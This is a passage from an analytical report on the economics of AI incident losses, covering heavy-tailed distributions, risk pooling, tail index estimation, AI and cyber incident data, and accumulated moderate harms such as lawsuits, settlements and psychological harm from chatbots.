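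The table compares three subexponential distributions for a developer with 400 incidents a year that cost $2 million each on average. For each level of total annual loss, it gives the approximate time between years that exceed that level, calculated with the corrected formula. The figures are roughest for the lowest level.

| Annual total above | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Pareto, α = 3 |
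|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion | 100 years | 80 years | 540,000 years |
| $10 billion | 4,000 years | 27,000 years | 820 million years |
| $100 billion | 140,000 years | 33 million years | 1 trillion years |

The single-large-loss principle holds for all three distributions. But with an α of 3, a year in which one incident doubles the total is too rare to matter to any company, and nearly all the bad years the developer could expect to see would come from an accumulation of smaller losses. With an α of 1.5, one incident would double the year's total about once a century. Compared with an α of 1.5, the lognormal makes losses above $1.6 billion slightly more likely and losses above $100 billion more than two hundred times less likely. Determining whether single incidents seriously threaten a particular developer therefore requires an estimate of its loss distribution.

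Banks and insurers often use the principle in reverse, to find the annual total that they have some small probability of exceeding. In the single-loss approximation, the total that a firm exceeds once in 1,000 years is the size that one incident exceeds with probability 1/(1,000 × λ). With 400 incidents a year, that is one incident in 400,000. When α is 1.5, the estimate is $3.6 billion, or $4.4 billion after adding the expected annual total of $800 million as a correction. When α is 3, the uncorrected estimate is $98 million, less than an eighth of what the developer loses in an average year. The correction raises it to about $900 million, still somewhat below the true figure of around $950 million.

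Hernández and colleagues tested approximations of this kind on lognormal and Pareto losses, mainly for totals that a firm exceeds once in 100 or once in 1,000 periods. The approximations were more accurate for rarer totals and, generally, for heavier tails, but less accurate as the number of losses grew. The usual correction, which adds the expected total, failed for Pareto losses as α approached 1 from above, because the average loss then grows without limit and the correction greatly overstates the answer. Their own method avoids this by averaging only the losses below the largest one, an average that is always finite.

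### Losses with an infinite mean

The single-large-loss principle still applies to a Pareto loss with an α of 1 or less, even though the loss has an infinite mean. In this case, the principle has a strange consequence for firms that try to share their risks.

Suppose n developers with independent power-law losses agree that each will pay an equal share of the total. A developer's share exceeds x when the total exceeds nx, and for high x the principle gives

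P(share > x) ≈ n · P(X > nx) ≈ n^(1−α) · P(X > x).

Pooling among 100 developers cuts the chance of a very large payment to a tenth if α is 1.5, but multiplies that chance by ten if α is 0.5.

For Pareto losses with an α of 1 or less, the damage is not confined to high levels. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that pooling independent losses raises the probability of exceeding every level above the minimum loss. Two developers with an α of 0.5 and a minimum loss of $1 million make a simple example. Alone, each has a probability of 1/√x of losing more than x million. If they split their losses equally, the probability becomes

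√(2x − 1)/x,

which is larger for every x above 1. The chance of paying more than $100 million, for instance, rises from 10 to 14 percent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to two competing effects. Pooling reduces what a member pays for its own losses but also makes it pay toward other members' losses. When losses have an infinite mean, other members' losses are so often enormous that even a share of one is a very large payment. The result also holds when each loss occurs only if a rare event triggers it, which is closer to how insurers model earthquakes and floods.

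This cannot happen when the losses have a finite mean, except in the trivial case where they are all identical. Each member's expected payment is the same with or without the pool, and a payment more likely to exceed every level would have a higher mean. Pooling can therefore raise the chance of exceeding some levels only if it lowers the chance of exceeding others.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden had already studied such "diversification disasters" in papers from 2009 and 2011, one on markets for catastrophic risk. Chen and colleagues left open whether spreading infinite-mean losses more evenly always increases the risk. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) reports a later proof that it does for independent Pareto losses, even when their distributions differ.

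The practical meaning of these theorems is less clear. Researchers have fitted infinite-mean models to losses from nuclear accidents and fraud, among other things, so the case isn't purely theoretical. But someone who is risk-averse can't use expected utility to choose between pooling and going alone, because both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The comparison does matter to a regulator who limits the probability that a firm's losses exceed its capital, because a pool of developers with losses of this kind would then need more capital than the same developers would need separately.

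### Losses with a ceiling

Every real loss has a limit, whether it falls on a developer, an insurer or society as a whole. If a loss X cannot exceed some ceiling u, then e^(sX) cannot exceed e^(su), so X is not heavy-tailed. Strictly speaking, Premise 1 is therefore false of every real loss.

Losses below the ceiling can still follow a power law, so that objection is weaker than it seems. Vezzani and colleagues study a particle that makes jumps of power-law length at a fixed speed. Its speed limits how far it can travel in a given time, so the mean, variance and all higher moments of that distance are finite. A single long jump still explains the unusually long distances, and their probabilities follow a power law well below the maximum.

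The shape of the loss distribution near its ceiling depends on what imposes the ceiling. Gollini and Rougier (2018) model an insurer's annual hurricane losses in *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses*. They point out that a policy limit u turns every larger loss into a loss of exactly u, so a loss of exactly u has a positive probability. They criticise the common practice of using a smooth distribution that ends at u, because it gives that loss zero probability. A smooth distribution may be more realistic when the limit on damage is physical.

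With a $50 billion ceiling on the cost of each incident, the yearly total in the example of 400 incidents with an α of 1.5 would still pass $20 billion about once in 12,000 years, and one incident would still almost always be responsible. But the total would pass $60 billion less than once in 100 million years, compared with about once in 66,000 years without the ceiling. The single-large-loss principle fails above the ceiling because one incident normally couldn't take the total to $60 billion, so the developer would need at least two enormous ones in the same year.

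A ceiling on losses also makes the mean finite, but the mean may then depend mostly on where the ceiling is. With an α of 0.5 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the average loss is about $630 million with a ceiling of $100 billion, and $6.3 billion with a ceiling of $10 trillion. Two analysts who agreed on the probability of every loss below $100 billion could therefore differ tenfold about the average.

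A ceiling on losses does not remove the danger in pooling either. If the two developers with an α of 0.5 each face a ceiling of $100 billion, pooling still raises the chance that each pays more than $1 billion from 3.2 to 4.5 percent. But it makes payments near the ceiling much less likely. Alone, each developer has a 0.4 percent chance of losing more than $60 billion. For each to pay that much in the pool, both would have to lose more than $20 billion, which has a probability of only 0.005 percent. Chen and colleagues cite a related 2007 result of Ibragimov and Walden, that diversification can still make the total of certain infinite-mean losses more spread out after truncation, if the cut-off is high enough.

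For a developer with a surplus of $10 billion, a $50 billion ceiling on the loss from a single incident would make almost no difference to the chance that one year's losses exceed the surplus. A $5 billion ceiling would make a large difference, because no single incident could exhaust the surplus from its starting level. Past losses may not help much in deciding which ceiling applies, because if the largest loss on record is $1 billion, the record looks much the same under either.

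## Whether losses from AI incidents are heavy-tailed

Premise 1 of the argument is that loss severities are heavy-tailed. Since every real loss has a ceiling, the useful version of the premise is that losses roughly follow a power law up to sizes that could ruin a developer, with a tail index low enough for large incidents to matter. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether this is true of AI. Records of AI incidents often contain a severity rating but no monetary estimate of the harm, and the better data on very large losses come from other industries.

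### What an estimate requires

Estimating a tail index is simple if the losses are known in money. Suppose k losses exceed some threshold h and follow a Pareto distribution above it. The logarithm of each loss divided by h then has an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α, so the natural estimate of α is

k / [ln(X₁/h) + … + ln(Xₖ/h)].

The standard error of the estimated tail index α is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. If 25 such losses give an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.3, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. The expected loss is infinite at 0.9 unless something limits the size of individual losses, while at 2.1 it is finite and the largest 1 percent of losses account for only 9 percent of it. Narrowing the interval to between 1.4 and 1.6 would take about 860 losses above the threshold.

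### Severity ratings of AI incidents

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors compile largely from press reports. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the description.

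The study finds that environmental, infrastructure and property harms are the most concentrated, meaning that incidents bunch together at the same rating. This is not evidence that a few incidents do most of the damage. One of the study's two indices, a multidimensional version of the Gini coefficient, would equal 0.462 if every incident had the same rating in all three columns. Environmental harm scores 0.461, so nearly all incidents must share one environmental rating. That rating must be low, because environmental harm comes last on the study's separate measure of severity. The concentration index would be just as high if all those incidents had a rating of 5. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not indicate greater severity.

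Ratings for a single kind of harm also don't show whether losses are heavy-tailed. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10, or about 1 in 150, have a rating of 5. If financial losses follow a Pareto distribution and an incident gets the top rating when its loss is at least R times the minimum, the tail index is ln 150/ln R. That is 2.2 if R is 10, 1.1 if R is 100, and 0.5 if R is 10,000. The ratings rank losses but do not fix R, so they are compatible with all three values. The top rating also has no upper limit, so the ratings don't show how much the ten worst incidents differ from one another.

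Press coverage also biases the data, because larger losses are more likely to make the news. Suppose a loss ten times as large is about three times as likely to be in the database. Losses with a true α of 1.5 would then appear to have an α of about 1.0. This bias disappears only for losses so large that the press always reports them.

The database also covers many kinds of algorithmic and automated systems besides frontier AI. For example, one 2018 entry concerns harm to airplane passengers and crew. Even a perfect estimate of the severity distribution for the whole database might not apply to a company that trains general-purpose models.

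### Incidents per unit of use

The finding that incidents with frontier AI fell by about 80 percent per unit of use between 2023 and 2025 concerns frequency, the other half of the collective risk model. Trout and colleagues describe how the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company calculated it. The company averaged four series to make an index of incidents:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI;
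- OpenAI's disclosures, which include its content moderation measures and the notices it received under European law;
- Anthropic's disclosures, which include the number of accounts it banned;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which it counted 173 filed in the three years.

The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts twice to offset the weight of consumer use in the other series.

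From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its initial level and the usage index rose to 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to about 20 percent of its 2023 level. Removing any one series puts the 2025 ratio between 11 and 31 percent of that level. Removing two at a time still leaves a clear fall in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception removes both the database incidents and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

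These checks cannot correct for bias in the series themselves. The press may report fewer AI failures as people come to see them as routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention AI now receives. That would make the fall look larger than it was. But companies that invest in detection find more misuse, and their counts include harm they prevented. Failures inside businesses that use AI often remain private.

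The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation series grew by a factor of 5.1 and the number of ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the series fell by about 12 percent relative to messages. This covers only one year, and better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. Still, the comparison is a reason to treat the 80 percent figure as only a rough indication of direction.

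The study acknowledges that even a reliable ratio would leave severity unknown. Its only evidence on severity is a few examples, from the airline's refund policy to the wrongful-death suits. The growth in the worst loss across these examples is weak evidence about the tail index, α. The largest of n Pareto losses grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α), so with an α of 1.5, having 3.8 times as many incidents would make the year's largest loss about 2.4 times as large even if the severity distribution stayed the same. The increase in these examples is far greater than that, so typical severities may well have risen too. But higher typical severities would not imply a heavier tail, since multiplying every loss by ten leaves α unchanged.

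Trout and colleagues' warning about heavy-tailed losses applies only if little effort goes into controlling the worst outcomes. They point out that many firms depend on a few model providers, and that Anthropic's Mythos models, with their safeguards off, found unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. These facts make a very large incident easier to imagine, but they don't show how likely one is.

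The condition matters because precautions can change the mix of severities. American anesthesiologists and their insurers pooled records of malpractice claims and used them to spread safer methods. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent in the 1970s to 32 percent by the 1990s. A similar effort in AI could outdate a tail index estimated from today's incidents.

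### A power law from crossing a threshold

Some researchers have looked for theoretical reasons to expect heavy tails. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) considers a system that changes abruptly when a control parameter, such as its computing resources, its autonomy or the strength of an attack on it, crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, the system is safe and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a different state, and the loss depends on how far that state is from safety.

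A threshold alone does not produce a power law. If crossing it always cost $100 billion, the loss would be either zero or $100 billion, much like the catastrophe in the illustrative book of losses. Perrier has to assume more:

- One parameter determines whether the system jumps and where it ends up.
- The parameter varies at random, with some probability of falling on either side of the threshold.
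- The loss increases steadily with x.
- Either the loss grows without limit as c gets close to the threshold from above, or c itself can become very large and has a suitable tail.

The last assumption determines the shape of the tail. Take the case in which the loss is greatest just past the threshold, and suppose it equals K/(c − c*)^r. The loss then exceeds y only if c lies within a distance (K/y)^(1/r) above the threshold. If f is the probability density of c at that point,

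P(loss > y) ≈ f · (K/y)^(1/r),

which is a power law with α equal to 1/r. With r equal to 1, the expected loss would be infinite. This works mathematically, but it describes a system that does the most damage when it has barely crossed the line, and it is hard to think of a reason why an AI system would behave that way.

Perrier's own theorem differs from this derivation. In it, a loss exceeds y exactly when c exceeds the threshold by at least some margin, and that margin shrinks to zero as y grows. Taken literally, this would leave a fixed probability of a loss greater than any given amount, however large.

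The paper's working example, a fold, belongs to the other case. There x grows as the square root of c − c*, so it is zero at the threshold. If the loss is proportional to x², it is proportional to c − c* and has the same kind of tail as c. A power law for losses then requires a power law for c, which is what the argument was meant to explain. A steeper loss function can make the tail heavier: if c has an exponential distribution and the loss is proportional to x⁶, the loss has a Weibull tail with exponent 1/3, which is heavy but not a power law.

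Perrier calls this a toy model and does not fit it to any data. The model could become useful if researchers identified such a parameter in a real system, because a developer could then monitor the parameter and keep it well below the threshold. Until then, the model shows that heavy tails are possible under certain assumptions about AI, but not that those assumptions are true.

### A model that leaves out the smaller losses

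Carpenter and colleagues treat the risk from frontier AI as the sum of a continuous part and sudden jumps:

X(t) = at + σw(t) − (Z₁ + … + Z_N(t)).

The continuous part has trend a and random fluctuations of size σ. The jumps, Z, are losses from catastrophes, which occur at random times. To estimate the jumps, the authors propose "dark speculation", in which one group writes detailed accounts of imaginary catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each.

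This process ignores the continuous part, as the paper acknowledges. Developer A's 400 moderate incidents a year would belong almost entirely to that part, so dark speculation would leave them out. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether catastrophes cause greater losses than accumulated moderate harms. The paper defends the separation partly by arguing that regulators and developers should concentrate on extreme surprises. That is close to the conclusion in step 5, so using the model to support step 5 would be circular.

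Another difficulty is that the model's formulas for what an analyst misses by not speculating require the jump size Z to have a moment-generating function, E[e^(sZ)]. On the usual definition, E[e^(sZ)] must be finite for every s in some interval around zero. Heavy-tailed losses fail this condition by definition, so the formulas don't cover power-law or lognormal losses.

The paper allows a looser reading because it writes losses as negative numbers. The average is always finite for a negative Z and a positive s, and letting s shrink to zero recovers whichever moments exist. That reading includes the lognormal distribution, but the paper's variance formulas would still exclude any power law with an α of 2 or less. In a Pareto distribution with a larger α, the largest 1 percent of losses account for less than a tenth of the expected loss.

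Splitting losses into continuous losses and jumps does not require this condition, and Carpenter and colleagues cite other work that allows extreme jumps. Losses with a ceiling also satisfy the condition. So their framework could handle heavy-tailed losses, but some of their results do not apply to the cases where rare incidents would matter most.

### Cyber losses

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because cyber losses also spread through shared software. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts with a published list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each with economic losses of at least $800 million. Only six occurred in the past decade, too few to fit a distribution, so the paper adds "cyber kittens", events that hit at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion.

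The researchers used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a common source. They found more than 150 common-source events, or "cyber kittens", with over 5,000 related claims. They checked 300 of those claims by hand and found four errors. They measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to years in which they had fewer claims. Insurance payments would have been a poor measure of size because they leave out any loss below the deductible or above the policy limit.

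A power law fits the victim counts well. Its density exponent is 1.74, so the tail index is 0.74, and raising the victim threshold tenfold makes events above it about 5.5 times as rare. If losses followed the same law with no upper limit, the expected loss would be infinite.

Other distributions fit just as well, however. Henderson and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and compared the power law with a lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cut-off. Both alternatives fit slightly better on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. Both have a finite mean, and the power law with a cut-off is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The researchers used the pure power law for their projections because they wanted a worst case.

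The table shows those projections relative to the breach of the MOVEit file-transfer software, the largest event in the data. The dollar figures assume that MOVEit cost $2 billion and that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
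| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474 years | 1,904 years |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The return period of 206 years is an average over fits that differ widely. It also makes a $200 billion event look less likely than the fits imply, because averaging return periods gives a longer period than averaging the annual probabilities and converting the result to a return period. For example, two equally plausible fits with return periods of 50 and 362 years have an average return period of 206 years, but their average annual probability is 1 in 88.

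The older record also casts doubt on the projections. The model predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, there were nine events that large between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then was ten times as costly as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which the list puts at $1.7 billion. This may be a fair defence of the ten-fold estimate for recent years, but it also suggests that the rate of large events changes over time. If it does, five years of claims are a poor basis for estimating the frequency of events that occur centuries apart.

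Converting victim counts to dollar losses is another weak point. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger. If losses grew as the number of victims to the power 0.7, their tail index would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, so the expected loss would be finite. Even the losses from well-known events are uncertain. Trout and colleagues put American losses from the CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions of dollars, more than ten times the figure in the list of catastrophes.

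### Which losses resemble those from AI

Cyber catastrophes are probably the best comparison for a defect in an AI model that many firms use. They are less useful for a single customer's lawsuit, because the data leave out events with only one victim. The data also measure victims' losses, which may be far more than the software supplier had to pay, so they are a better guide to society's losses than to the developer's.

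Bank losses from fraud, failed systems, mistakes and litigation more closely resemble the costs a developer would pay itself, because they fall on one firm and many end in a settlement. But the infinite-mean models of fraud that Chen and colleagues mention may not apply to AI incidents. A fraudster can take only the money within reach, while an AI-assisted biological attack could do damage unrelated to the developer's size.

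Like the worst AI scenarios, nuclear accidents are rare and potentially enormous, and in both industries a few operators run complex systems. Unlike a reactor, though, an AI model can have copies running in many places. The nuclear industry's risks also changed over time. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a mutual insurer and an institute for inspecting one another's plants and sharing incident data. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents, such as partial core melts, then became much less common.

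A developer could face all of these kinds of loss, so its severity distribution would be a mixture, in which even a very rare type of incident can determine the tail. Suppose 999 in 1,000 incidents have an α of 3 and the other one has an α of 1.1, with a minimum loss of $1 million for both. The rare type accounts for most losses above about $38 million. Only about one incident in 27,000 is that large, so a developer with 400 incidents a year would wait an average of 68 years for one. Until then, it would estimate an α of about 3 from its records, which would contain no sign of the incidents that could ruin it.

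### Short records and imagined catastrophes

The shortage of data is most serious for catastrophes. A catastrophe with an annual probability of 1 in 50 has an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of not occurring in ten years. Ten years without one would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with any annual probability up to 26 percent.

A decade without a catastrophe also does little to distinguish the two annual probabilities in the illustrative book of losses, 1 in 50 and 1 in 200. Someone who initially thought them equally likely would afterwards give 1 in 200 a probability of 54 percent. The odds would reach ten to one only after about 150 years without a catastrophe. Pooling developers' records helps if their catastrophes are independent. At 1 in 50 each, five developers would have only a 36 percent chance of all avoiding a catastrophe for ten years. If the same event would hit all five, their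 combined record would be little more informative than one developer's.

AI also changes too quickly for a long record of incidents to describe one stable risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months. Ten years of data would cover about fifteen such cycles, and incidents from the earliest might have little relevance to the latest.

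Judgement can fill some of the gap. Carpenter and colleagues take as a model the scenarios the US government sends to insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. One describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers then estimate their losses, although no such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for a probability, which the terrorism exercise mostly leaves out.

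Carpenter and colleagues show why ignoring imagined events leads to underestimates. If analysts who rely on history have a probability π of noticing a danger anyway, they underestimate its expected cost by a fraction 1 − π. For a 1 in 50 annual chance of losing $100 billion and a π of one-quarter, they would miss $1.5 billion of the $2 billion in expected annual losses. However, this shortfall is relative to the estimates of people who speculate about scenarios, not to the true expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the speculators' loss estimates average out to zero, and admit that the estimates can't be checked without a real catastrophe.

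The errors may not average out. If the true annual probability of each of the twenty dangers in the earlier example were 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1 in 200 a year instead of 1 in 50, and catastrophes would no longer dominate the expected loss. Few people can reliably tell dangers with these two probabilities apart. Carpenter and colleagues point out that scenario writers may also favour dramatic events or those they understand.

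Past estimates of losses from cyber disasters have also varied widely. According to Henderson and colleagues, early studies put worst-case losses at 0.2 to 2 percent of GDP, partly because they used different methods. A later study applied one method to six extreme scenarios and still estimated losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. Some of that range reflects real differences between the scenarios, but insurers still have a lot of choice about which to plan for.

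Underwriters may overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. In a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, nearly half the respondents thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but in a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers' careful choice of customers could explain the whole difference. They find a more encouraging precedent in nuclear power, where they say insurers set remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s despite very little data.

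The company disclosures in the incident index can't provide the missing check. OpenAI and Anthropic count banned accounts and reports of abusive content, among other things, but these counts don't give the loss from each case, and in some cases no harm occurred. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a shared database that would combine public reports with insurers' private records. If the database included the amount of each loss, it could eventually support a proper estimate of α for losses of ordinary size.

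Applying that estimate to catastrophes would still require extrapolation. Suppose the database contained enough losses to place α between 1.4 and 1.6, and the same power law held from $100 million to $100 billion. Losses above $100 billion would then be 16,000 to 63,000 times rarer than losses above $100 million. That fourfold range is as wide as the range between annual probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in 200.

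## Accumulated moderate harms

Estimates of catastrophic losses depend on extrapolation, but moderate harms from AI already occur in large numbers. One can argue from the formula for expected loss alone that these harms make up most of a developer's risk. Each additional user adds some chance of a bad answer, a damaged file or a lawsuit, so total expected loss from these harms grows with use even if each loss stays small. With enough users, it exceeds the expected loss from any catastrophe whose probability and size stay fixed.

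### The break-even point

Suppose a developer has λ moderate incidents a year, with an average cost of μ, and an annual probability p of a catastrophe that costs L. The moderate incidents have the larger expected cost when

λμ > pL, or λ > pL/μ.

The table gives this break-even number of moderate incidents a year for a catastrophe that costs $100 billion.

| Average moderate loss | Catastrophe 1 in 50 | Catastrophe 1 in 200 | Catastrophe 1 in 10,000 |
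|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 670,000 | 170,000 | 3,300 |
| $100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| $20 million | 100 | 25 | 1 every two years |

These numbers are small compared with the number of people who use chatbots. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. If one in 40,000 of them lost $100,000 each year, those 20,000 losses would be enough to match even the 1 in 50 catastrophe.

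The total harm from moderate incidents can grow even as models become safer. The incident index rose to 3.8 times its initial level in two years, although incidents became rarer per unit of use. At that growth rate, moderate harms in the illustrative book would match a 1 in 50 catastrophe in about a year.

This assumes that the chance of a catastrophe stays the same while use grows. If that chance doubles whenever the number of moderate incidents doubles, catastrophe keeps its two-thirds share of the expected loss. The expected loss from catastrophe might grow even faster, because a more capable model can help an attacker do more damage and wider access gives more attackers the chance. The argument for accumulation therefore holds only if the expected loss from moderate harms grows faster than that from catastrophe, and records of past incidents can't establish that.

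A developer can budget for moderate harms that are as predictable as those in the illustrative book, even if they make up most of its expected loss. Such harms can ruin the developer only if their average cost exceeds what it can afford, or if something makes many of them more frequent or more expensive at once.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises a count of lawsuits that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re made with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurer Testudo. Suits related to generative AI in the United States grew by 978 percent from 2021 to 2025 and passed 700 in total. Growth was 59 percent from 2023 to 2024 and 137 percent the following year. If these percentages refer to annual filings, about 350 of the suits were filed in 2025.

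This total is far above the 173 suits in the incident index but below the number of consumer suits that Trout and colleagues cite for 2025 alone, so the counts must use different definitions. Gallagher Re's count rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, the same increase as in the incident index. This fits the idea that total harm can rise while each use becomes safer, but it is weak confirmation because lawsuits are one of the four series in the index. Testudo also sells insurance against such suits, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

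Many of these losses fall on the businesses that use AI. According to Risk & Insurance, courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool and hold the organisation that deploys it responsible for what it produces. Standard contracts also cap the amount a customer can recover from an AI vendor at twelve months of fees. A developer with 10,000 business customers could therefore cause far more harm than it pays for.

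Such a limit doesn't bind members of the public who never signed the contract. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI faced around 80 injury and state government suits and 29 copyright suits, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints that arrived within two days that month. Eight came from state attorneys general, who coordinated their cases and used the same lawyers. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Four came from individuals represented by Tech Justice Law, which had already filed a dozen complaints against the company.

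Several families have sued AI developers over deaths. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes suits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, a mass shooting at Florida State University, and the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and attributes it at least partly to his misuse of the product. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* points out that such allegations do not by themselves establish liability. But developers may have fewer defences than social media companies had. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230, the law that shields American websites from liability for what their users post, as a defence for chatbots. She also reports that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots,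 has settled claims against it.

So far, users, their families and other victims have borne the deaths and injuries, while OpenAI has faced legal costs and the risk of damages. If each of the 80 suits cost OpenAI $20 million, which Trout and colleagues consider possible for a wrongful-death settlement, the total would be $1.6 billion. The state suits could cost much more. Meta agreed to a $16.7 billion settlement in August 2026 after states sued it over social media addiction. Chat GPT Is Eating the World argues that OpenAI's potential liabilities now make bankruptcy worth considering.

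Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion plus interest to settle a copyright lawsuit that three authors had filed the year before. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled first payments of about 70 percent of each award for the week of 23 November. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026) reported that week that the novelist Courtney Milan had received her first payment and expected the rest early in 2027.

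The developer did bear this loss. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which shows that the company paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. By then the company could easily afford the settlement, which was about 1 percent of the $131 billion it had on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. More claims may follow, because some 350 authors opted out of the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and music publishers and Canadian news publishers have brought their own cases.

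US copyright law normally allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the total for the same 482,000 books could have been anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion. The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* mentions potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would require more works than the settlement covers, though Anthropic had saved more than seven million pirated books.

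The number of works was nearly certain, but a single verdict would have set the damages for all of them. The liability also arose from one practice, keeping pirated copies of books in a central library. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the judge ruled this was not fair use, although training on books was. The next section considers whether to count the result as one incident or 482,000.

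### Harms that rarely reach a court

Some harms hardly resemble incidents because they continue at low severity across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call these "standing conditions" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their main example is psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

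OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), applied the 0.07 percent figure only to possible signs of psychosis or mania. It gave a separate figure of 0.15 percent for users whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

These figures count people in distress, many of whom would have been distressed without ChatGPT, and some of whom it may have helped. The loss depends on how often ChatGPT made things worse. If it made things worse for one in 100 of the 500,000 people in a year, at an average cost of $100,000 each, the loss would be $500 million. At one in ten, the loss would be $5 billion, well above the $2 billion expected cost of the catastrophe in the illustrative book. OpenAI's percentages are compatible with either rate. Users, their families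 and health services would bear nearly all of this cost, and OpenAI would pay only through lawsuits, penalties or lost customers.

Evidence also suggests that some harms are becoming more common per conversation. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude models for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential of this kind, but the proportion increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The incident index includes no comparable data.

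Deepfakes can harm people who have never used the system that made them. At the peak of one episode, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to an estimate by the research group AI Forensics, cited by Gomez and colleagues. A full day at that rate would produce 160,000 images. If each image did $1,000 of harm to the person depicted, an arbitrary figure, two million images would match the illustrative catastrophe's expected annual cost. The people depicted bear that harm, and xAI shares the cost only if they sue or regulators fine the company. The harm also wouldn't count under California's definition of a catastrophe, because humiliation is neither a serious injury in the usual sense nor damage to property.

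Gomez and colleagues suggest managing moderate harms as banks manage fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day, so it sets a tolerance and investigates when losses rise above it. A developer could do the same with the rate of harmful conversations, instead of waiting for one severe enough to report. It would first need an agreed definition of harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap but are too different to compare or add together.

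### Asbestos and Deepwater Horizon

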